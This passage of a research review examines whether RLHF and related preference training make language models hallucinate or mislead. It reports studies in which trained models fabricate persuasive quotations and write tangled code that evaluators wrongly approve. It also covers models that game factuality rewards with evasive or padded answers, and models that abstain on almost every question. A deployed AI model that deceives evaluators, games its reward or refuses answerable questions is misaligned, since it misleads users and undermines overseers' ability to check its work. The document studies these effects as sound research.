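Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, reached a less favourable result with public data. They trained Llama 7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on about 100,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness collection. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained one copy of the fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO. The reward model for PPO ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly.

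They tested the models at each stage for toxicity, stereotypes, moral judgement, privacy and truthfulness. Truthfulness fell by an average of 25% from the pretrained models to those trained with PPO or DPO. This appears to be a relative change, judging by the other results. For example, the reported 31% improvement in moral judgement corresponds to a fall in the error rate from 56.8% to about 39%. The 25% fall in truthfulness could therefore mean a drop from 28% correct to 21%.

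The truthfulness test also used TruthfulQA, but in multiple-choice form. The model had to pick the true answer from four or five options, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%. Li and colleagues chose this format because checking written answers takes more labour. The test can't detect invented facts, because the model only chooses among statements that other people wrote. It also can't detect a change in abstention, because "I don't know" earns no credit. A model may pick the wrong option and still give a true answer when it writes freely, or the reverse. The result is a good reason to doubt that preference training automatically improves truthfulness, but it is weak evidence about fabrication.

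This evidence is also mostly about an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate the answers that raters had preferred. Li and colleagues report that this stage contributed most of the fall, although they class the effects of PPO and DPO as negative too. The raters' preferences could therefore have done harm before the reward model scored any answers, because they determined which texts the model copied.

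To look for the cause, the team estimated how much each training example contributed to the changes. Their method approximates how a model's loss would change if one example had more weight, without retraining the model for each one. They also identified pairs that seemed likely to do harm. In one, a user asks which candy sells best in the US. The preferred reply says that there is a lot of candy and suggests asking about a particular kind, while the rejected reply says that the industry's sales data aren't public. Neither reply names a candy, and a model would learn little about accuracy from the pair.

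Li and colleagues got the opposite result from OpenAI on the same questions, but their answer format, preference data and model sizes were different. Size may be part of the explanation, because OpenAI's smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size in human evaluations. Other researchers also got opposite results from the same questions when they compared DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning version, R1.

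### Wrong answers that convince people

A model can give as many wrong answers after training as before and still do more harm if people become worse at noticing them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they could check correctness independently.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The team kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer to each question, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve programming challenges from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests for its problem, an average of 34.

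The policy for QuALITY was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on answers and arguments. The team optimised it with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B on correct solutions and then gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest official tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

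People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced them. The 35 evaluators for QuALITY had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 programming evaluators, students with Python experience, had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. The table shows the results before and after RLHF. "Wrong answers approved" covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

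| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken judgements | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after RLHF, but evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors either, since evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions on QuALITY and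 spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF on APPS.

Before RLHF, the models already fabricated evidence, but often clumsily, with quotations unrelated to the answer. They also sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed at once. After RLHF, the fabrications were more persuasive. When asked about redirecting funds towards open-access journals, for example, the trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with made-up quotations full of statistics on the economic benefits. An evaluator agreed and gave the statistics as the reason. Other arguments used real but selective quotations, or contained a subtle error about cause and effect.

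In programming, the trained model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled code. Evaluators could no longer follow the logic, so they relied on their own small tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but an evaluator could easily find the error in it. This half of the study concerns hidden errors in general rather than hallucination, because a faulty program isn't a false statement.

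The QuALITY half of Wen and colleagues' study suggests that people became worse at catching hallucination. Even this half doesn't show that hallucination became more common, because the study did not count fabrications before and after training. The possible decline in detection casts some doubt on measurements that rely on human judges, including OpenAI's count of made-up information. Suppose contractors caught 80% of the fine-tuned model's fabrications but only 60% of InstructGPT's. The reported rates of 7.8% and 17.2% would then correspond to true rates of about 10% and 29%. Having the source text may not have protected OpenAI's contractors from this problem, since the QuALITY evaluators had it too.

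Persuasive errors could also damage later training. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. If raters approve more wrong answers in each round, each new reward model learns from worse labels.

### Rewarding correctness instead

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward that depended only on correctness. On QuALITY, the model earned the reward only if it chose the right option, and on APPS only if its program passed every official test. People then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. The model was correct more often. Approval of its answers rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than in the main experiment.

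This is close to the comparison needed to isolate the effect of a faulty reward, because the team changed the reward and kept the task. But the two rewards for QuALITY differ in two ways. The correctness reward uses the correct answers, and it ignores the argument, so the model gains nothing by arguing well. Evaluators found its explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure. The experiment therefore can't show whether models mislead people less because the reward uses the correct answers or because it doesn't reward persuasion. A reward that scored the choice for correctness and the argument for quality would help to separate the two explanations. In programming there was no separate argument to score, and evaluators became both more confident and better calibrated.

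### What the reward model could not see

The main dispute about the study is over what information was available during training. The evaluators had the passage, but the reward models for QuALITY did not. Wen and colleagues list the inputs to the task-specific reward model as the question, the two options, the model's choice and its argument. Such a reward model can score how good an argument sounds, but it cannot check the argument against the passage.

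Other researchers later inspected the code and found that the policy also lacked information. During training, the code cut each passage to roughly a tenth of the average passage length before showing it to the policy. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that about 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy could do little but guess and defend its guess. The fine-tuned model available with the code chose option B 88.5% of the time, and after PPO the models gave the same letter on about 98% of questions. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each solution to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

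The same researchers then fixed and re-ran one setting, QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Because Llama 2 couldn't read such long inputs, they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and marked for the reward model which quotations occurred in the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In their reproduction of the original setting, accuracy had fallen slightly while the reward rose.

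To find out which fix mattered, the researchers went back to the shortened passages and again hid the passage from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Full passages therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy. The change of model, the change of prompts, or both removed the decline, but the researchers did not test the two separately.

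The re-run covered only one of the three settings and included no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the repaired model, which was right 72% of the time, was less persuasive when it was wrong. The researchers accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they argue that the original experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

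The original team replied that they had withheld information from the reward models deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer they rate, and that earlier experiments on debate between models had also used judges without access to the passage. The critics answered that those judges had other help, such as verified quotations or an opposing debater. The team defended the shortened passages on the grounds that several popular training libraries truncate inputs and many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They added that they had never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive anyone, but conceded that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable.

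The critics have the better case against generalising from the figures. A developer who wanted correct answers about a document would normally let the policy read it, so the 24-point increase probably overstates what happens in an ordinary system. But the study is still a useful example of training against an uninformed reward. A reward model that cannot see the passage gives true and false answers the same score when their arguments are equally good, so training should improve the arguments but not the accuracy, which is roughly what happened in the experiment.

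An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model chooses the wrong option half the time, and half of its arguments are polished and half are clumsy, whether the option is right or wrong. People approve 70% of wrong answers with polished arguments and 40% of those with clumsy ones. If the reward model scores polished arguments one point higher, training at β = 0.5 raises their share from 50% to 88%. The model is still wrong half the time, but people now approve 66% of its wrong answers instead of 55%.

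Real raters are sometimes in the same position as that reward model, for example when they have the document but no time to read it. The repaired experiment suggests that giving the grader the evidence can make the same kind of training helpful instead of useless, but this isn't possible for questions on which nobody has the evidence.

### Indifference to truth

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead measures whether a model becomes indifferent to the truth of what it asserts. It compares versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF on the Marketplace, BullshitEval and Political Neutrality tests. It tracks four forms of speech that disregards the truth and rates how badly each could mislead users into poor decisions. It concludes that indifference to truth emerges "systematically" when RLHF optimises for the preferences people express.

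A model can be indifferent to the truth and still make few false statements. Suppose a shopping assistant knows which of 100 products have a feature that customers want, but claims the feature for every product. It is completely indifferent to the truth, yet it makes only 5 false claims if 95 of the products have the feature, and 30 if 70 do. A hallucination test would score these two cases very differently, even though the assistant behaves identically in both. An assistant can also mislead customers using only true statements, for instance by praising a product's battery and leaving out its safety record, and counting false claims would not detect this.

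Unlike a model that invents a birthday it never learned, the shopping assistant already has the facts, so teaching it more of them would not stop it from making false claims. The reward would have to penalise false claims by more than they gain in approval.

*Machine Bullshit* also tests five finished chat models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on political topics. Without versions from before RLHF to compare against, those results can't show what preference training contributed. The Llama comparisons are more informative on that point. Like the experiments on QuALITY, they suggest that counting false answers can miss part of the damage from an imperfect reward.

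## What happens when the reward is changed

The closest thing to a causal test is to change only the reward, keeping the starting model and training method the same. Kang and colleagues came close to this with their conservative reward model for biographies, as did Wen and colleagues when they rewarded correct answers instead of convincing ones. Other teams have included truthfulness or abstention in the reward, and most report large falls in hallucination. But some of the models they trained learned to score well by saying very little, changing the subject or refusing almost everything.

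### Adding factual comparisons to ordinary ones

In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B as an assistant in the usual two stages. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and then applied DPO. The preferences came from the fine-tuned model, which rated its own answers for how well they followed the instruction, so this standard reward is only a proxy for human preferences.

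The team then built a factuality reward that splits an answer into claims, checks each against retrieved documents and returns the share that are correct. For every instruction that called for facts, they paired the most factual of four answers with the least factual. They discarded pairs whose scores for following instructions differed widely, which left 3,315 pairs. The table shows the average numbers of true and false facts per answer on three tests. Alpaca Fact and FAVA are collections of varied factual requests. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of the model trained with the standard reward.

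| Pairs used for DPO | Biographies, true / false | Alpaca Fact, true / false | FAVA, true / false | Preferred to standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned only) | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 21.2 / 25.8 | 27.1% |
| Standard | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 50% |
| Factual only | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 15.9 | 40.8% |
| Standard and factual | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 | 27.1 / 23.3 | 51.7% |

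The standard reward increased the number of false claims on all three tests. It also increased the number of true ones, because answers got longer (by 22% for biographies). The average share of claims that were true fell slightly on biographies and FAVA but rose on Alpaca Fact, from 38.6% to 41.6%. So whether the standard reward made the model hallucinate more depends partly on whether one measures the number of false claims or their share of all claims.

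Using factual pairs alone brought false facts below their starting level on all three tests, but the judge usually preferred the standard model's answers. Using both kinds of pair kept the answers as helpful as with the standard reward. It also removed more than half of the extra false facts in biographies and all of them on the other two tests.

Lin and colleagues also changed the supervised stage. For factual instructions, they replaced the human answers with the pretrained model's own, so that fine-tuning would not teach facts the model lacked. False facts per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5 before any DPO, a larger drop than from adding the factual pairs. Standard DPO then raised the number to 28.7. Adding the factual pairs to DPO barely changed it (28.5), though true facts rose from 24.0 to 25.9.

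### Swapping misordered pairs

*FLAME* adds new pairs to the training data, whereas *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) corrects the existing ones using a method called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer 0 if it is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. When the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Australia and the preferred answer is a confident paragraph about Sydney, while the rejected answer is "Canberra", F-DPO makes "Canberra" the preferred answer.

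The labels also enter the loss, which becomes

−log σ(β [m − λ · Δh])

Here m is the quantity that ordinary DPO increases, the log odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one relative to the reference model. Δh is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 if both answers are factual or neither is. When Δh is 0, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

Subtracting λ stops the training signal from fading. In ordinary DPO, the signal from a pair weakens as the policy comes to favour the preferred answer. At β = 0.1, it starts at 50% of its maximum strength and drops to 12% once m reaches 20. With λ = 100, the value that Chaduvula and colleagues recommend, it is above 99.9% at both points. Pairs that differ in truth therefore influence the training much more than pairs that differ only in style.

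The researchers trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, some of which contained errors that a language model had been told to insert. GPT-4o-mini then scored new answers from 0 to 10 for factuality. The table gives each model's hallucination rate, which is the share of its answers that scored below 5. For five of the models, the researchers also ran ordinary DPO on the swapped pairs.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Ordinary DPO, pairs swapped | F-DPO |
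|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | – | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | – | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. F-DPO gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO in every model, though Gemma 2 2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than before training.

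The runs with swapped pairs best isolate the effect of changing the reward, because they kept the same loss and answers and changed only the order within some pairs. Hallucination fell in all five models. In the four that ordinary DPO had made worse, it returned to roughly the starting rate or below. This is strong evidence that ranking errors in preference data can create new hallucinations. But the effect may be smaller with ordinary data, because the team balanced the different kinds of pair before swapping, which may have made misordered pairs unusually common.

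Another experiment tested whether training on pairs in which both answers are false does harm, since these pairs reward one falsehood over another. Removing all 10,000 of them lowered hallucination in two models and raised it in three. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the rate rose from 0.8% to 2.4%. These pairs therefore don't seem to be a major source of fabrication.

The measurements depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which both labelled the training data and scored the results. Its scores agreed well with human scores on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they also depended on things other than truth. In response to a request for material on breaking an agency's encryption, a reply that complied scored 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, while a partial refusal scored 9. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the model becoming more cautious.

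On AlpacaEval, a separate set of general requests, the gains were smaller. F-DPO produced fewer hallucinations than ordinary DPO for six of the seven models, but fewer than the starting model for only four. Helpfulness barely changed, apart from a slight fall for Qwen3-8B and a slight rise for Llama 3.2 1B.

### Giving abstention its own score

F-DPO corrects the ranking of true and false answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead changed the score for abstaining. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already tuned as assistants, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. A two-valued reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A three-valued reward was the same except that it gave 0 for an abstention. In both cases, a language model judged whether the answer was correct.

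GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under the two-valued reward, abstentions and errors score the same. Training discourages both equally if the group contains a correct answer and otherwise changes nothing, so it never encourages abstention. Under the three-valued reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for an error), an abstention scores above the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a group has one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. The average is −0.25, so training encourages the abstentions. With three right answers and one wrong one, the average is 0.25, so training discourages them. The effect reverses when half of the attempted answers are right, which matches the 50% threshold that the penalty formula gives for a one-point penalty.

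The table shows the shares of correct and false answers, averaged over CRAG and three other sets of questions. Nearly all the remaining responses are abstentions.

| Model and setting | Before training, correct / false | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
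| Llama, with retrieved documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Qwen, with retrieved documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |

The two-valued reward raised hallucination in three of the four settings, although it never scored a false answer above a true one. Abstention almost disappeared, as expected from the exam argument. Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued one lowered the rate of false answers by 29 to 58 percentage points and the rate of correct answers by 6 to 10 points.

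Wei and colleagues then tried other scores for abstention, using Llama with retrieved documents. Scoring abstention at −1 gives the two-valued reward. The results are only for CRAG.

| Score of abstention | Threshold for answering | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

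Each increase in the abstention score lowered the rate of false answers, a consistent pattern that is hard to explain by anything except the reward. Raising the score from −1 to 0 halved the rate of false answers and lowered the rate of correct ones by under four points. The last increase lowered the rate of false answers by less than four points and the rate of correct ones by six.

Wei and colleagues say that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but they measure balance as correct answers minus false ones, which also scores abstentions as 0. If the evaluation gave half a point for abstaining, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would score higher than the one trained with 0, at 51.6 to 49.2.

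The paper's RLHF comparison is also relevant to ordinary preference training. When the Llama model answered from memory, RLHF lowered false answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 35.3% but raised them on the three question sets not used for training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, false answers rose from 49.2% to 60.8%, while correct answers fell from 43.9% to 23.3%.

### Rewarding the steps

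The *TruthRL* reward does not depend on how the model reaches its answer. Li and Ng attribute much of the hallucination in reasoning models to such outcome-only rewards. Their training method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO), also checks each sentence of the reasoning. A verifier compares the sentence with Wikipedia passages relevant to the question and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait". The reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

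FSPO also changes how GRPO assigns credit. Normally, GRPO treats every token in an answer the same way, making them all more likely if the answer scored above its group's average and less likely if it scored below. FSPO reverses this for false sentences in above-average answers and true sentences in below-average ones. If a model reaches the right answer through an invented date, training therefore makes the sentence containing the date less likely but still makes the rest of the answer more likely.

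Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, accuracy on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0% and accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 35.7% to 75.5%. These figures compare the trained model with its starting point, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the factuality reward and how much from the rest of the training.

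Li and Ng also trained the model on the same data with a reward for the final answer only. FSPO did better than this answer-only version on HaluEval and MATH-500 throughout training. It also beat a version that added the factuality scores to the reward without reversing any signs. Responses were about as long under FSPO as under the answer-only reward, so shorter text doesn't explain the gain. But HaluEval is multiple-choice, so it is weak evidence about fabrication. Training on 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions gave worse results on HaluEval than training on 2,000.

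Checking the reasoning helped less consistently in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Peking University and Xiaomi. Verifying every claim in the chain of thought improved answers based on a supplied document but made answers to open questions less accurate. The researchers suspect that the verifier counted tentative ideas as false claims even when the model later corrected them. Results were more balanced when the model summarised its reasoning and the verifier checked only the summary.

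### True but less useful

The rewards in the Peking University and Xiaomi study show how much a policy can gain by answering fewer questions. On short questions, a correct answer received a reward of 1, a refusal 0.1 and an error 0, so guessing had a higher expected reward than refusing only if the guess had more than a 10% chance of being right. Before training, Qwen3-4B attempted 73% of SimpleQA questions and was right on about 4% of those. Afterwards, it attempted 15% and was right on 12% of those, just above the threshold. False answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% of all questions, and correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%.

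Another model, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, became more cautious before it learned to answer more questions correctly. In the first 40 training steps, its false answers on TriviaQA dropped steeply while its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rose substantially only after that.

For long answers, the reward gave 1 point if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise. It subtracted up to 0.2 points for lacking extra detail and up to 0.2 for faulty formatting. This strongly favours short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, four claims are all supported 81% of the time and fourteen claims 49% of the time. Even after losing 0.2 points for lack of detail, the short answer scores 0.61 on average and the long one 0.49.

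The table gives the average numbers of true and false claims per answer for the models trained with summarised reasoning, calculated from the reported claim counts and accuracies. FACTS Grounding supplies a document, unlike FActScore and LongFact.

| Model and test | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
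| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

On FActScore, where the models had mostly been inventing biographies, the training removed many false claims with little or no loss of true ones. On LongFact, where about 90% of Qwen3-4B's claims had already been true, it removed six true claims along with two false ones. Wang and colleagues call the short, evasive answers reward hacking and tried two remedies. Rewarding answers for containing more claims made them longer but less accurate. Rewarding answers that a judge rated more informative than the starting model's had little effect, perhaps because the judge gave higher ratings to the shorter, more accurate ones.

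A reward for detail can also encourage accurate answers that don't address the question, if it doesn't check relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early run in which they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were "not readily available", and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A model that recited the same accurate encyclopedia article for every question would also score well for precision and detail.

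Their final reward can combine three terms:

true claims / (all claims + 1) + λ · log(1 + true claims) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained by the same method with different combinations of these terms. The claim counts come from VeriScore, which automatically checks claims against web search results, and GPT-4o judged which answers were better. The table shows averages over six tests.

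| Reward | True claims | False claims | Share true | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50% |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, ten times the weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

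Every version made fewer false claims than the starting model, and those trained with only one or two of the reward terms made less than half as many. Some of this improvement came from supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which had already raised the share of true claims to 55.9%. Rewarding precision alone didn't make answers less detailed here, though Chen and colleagues had seen that happen in other work, but the judge preferred the starting model's answers. The version trained for precision and detail did best on the factual measures but lost 63% of comparisons because it padded its answers with true statements of little relevance. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by less than two percentage points and made the answers better than the starting model's.

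### Graders that are too strict

A factuality reward can also fail by marking correct answers wrong. Wei and colleagues repeated the *TruthRL* training with a simple rule-based checker, instead of a language model, judging the answers. The resulting model gave false answers to 3.6% of questions, the lowest hallucination rate of any of their models, but it abstained on about 96% and answered almost none correctly.

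The expected scores explain the collapse. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, but the checker recognises only a third of its correct answers because the rest are worded differently from the stored ones. The checker then marks 20% of all its answers correct, so answering earns −0.6 on average, while abstaining earns 0. Training therefore pushes the policy towards abstaining, even though most of its answers are correct.

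Strict checking makes training less effective even when abstention isn't part of the reward. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning substantially improved models' recall of facts on new questions, without any written reasoning. The gains collapsed when an exact-match check replaced a language model that judged meaning, because too few answers earned a reward. Gains were also limited for facts the models already recalled reliably, and for SimpleQA, where the models were almost never right at the start. A factuality reward therefore improves recall most when the model sometimes produces the right answer and the grader accepts it.

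A model that learns to abstain in training may also fail to do so in ordinary use. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues told the model in half of the training prompts to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. DeepSeek's chat model behaved similarly in the birthday test. A benchmark that includes the instruction can therefore show a large fall in hallucination that users would not see unless they also included it.

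### Errors added and errors left in place

A better reward may lower hallucination by removing errors that the model already made before either training run, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the old reward caused those errors. Finding out requires measuring the hallucination rate before either run as well as after training with each reward.

In the F-DPO experiments, for example, Qwen2-7B hallucinated on 18.2% of prompts before training, 23.8% after ordinary DPO and 8.2% after F-DPO. Ordinary DPO added 5.6 of the 15.6 points between the two trained versions, and the other 10 were there before training. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO lowered the rate from 42.4% to 30.2% and F-DPO lowered it further, so all of the difference consists of errors that ordinary DPO had left in place. In *TruthRL*, the two-valued reward added about 10 of the 43 points that separate the two rewards for Llama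 answering from memory. In the biographies from *FLAME*, by contrast, the standard reward had added all of the false facts that the factual pairs removed. These are net figures, so they could hide cases in which a reward corrected some answers and spoiled others.

The main results of Li and Ng, Wang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues compare models trained with a factuality reward to the starting model. They show that training on a reward can change how much a model hallucinates, but they include no model trained with an ordinary preference reward, so they can't show whether that kind of reward increases hallucination. Factuality rewards also use information that the starting model and a typical rater lack, such as search results, stored answers or Wikipedia passages. An improvement may therefore come from that information, whether or not an ordinary preference reward favours falsehood.

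A model can hallucinate more even when its training favours more accurate answers, so a rise in hallucination does not necessarily mean that the reward prefers falsehoods. In a pilot study for *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies. They used DPO, taking the preferred answers from a version of the model that could consult retrieved documents and the rejected answers from the version that could not. On average, 55% of the facts in the preferred answers were true, compared with 39% in the rejected ones. Yet after training, the share of true facts in the model's own biographies fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, and the number of false facts per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9.

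The labels mostly favoured the more truthful text, but that text contained facts the model had never learned, so the model probably learned to write details it didn't know. When the team instead ranked the model's own answers by factual accuracy, the share of true facts rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. Favouring truthful answers reduced hallucination only when the model could have written those answers from what it knew.
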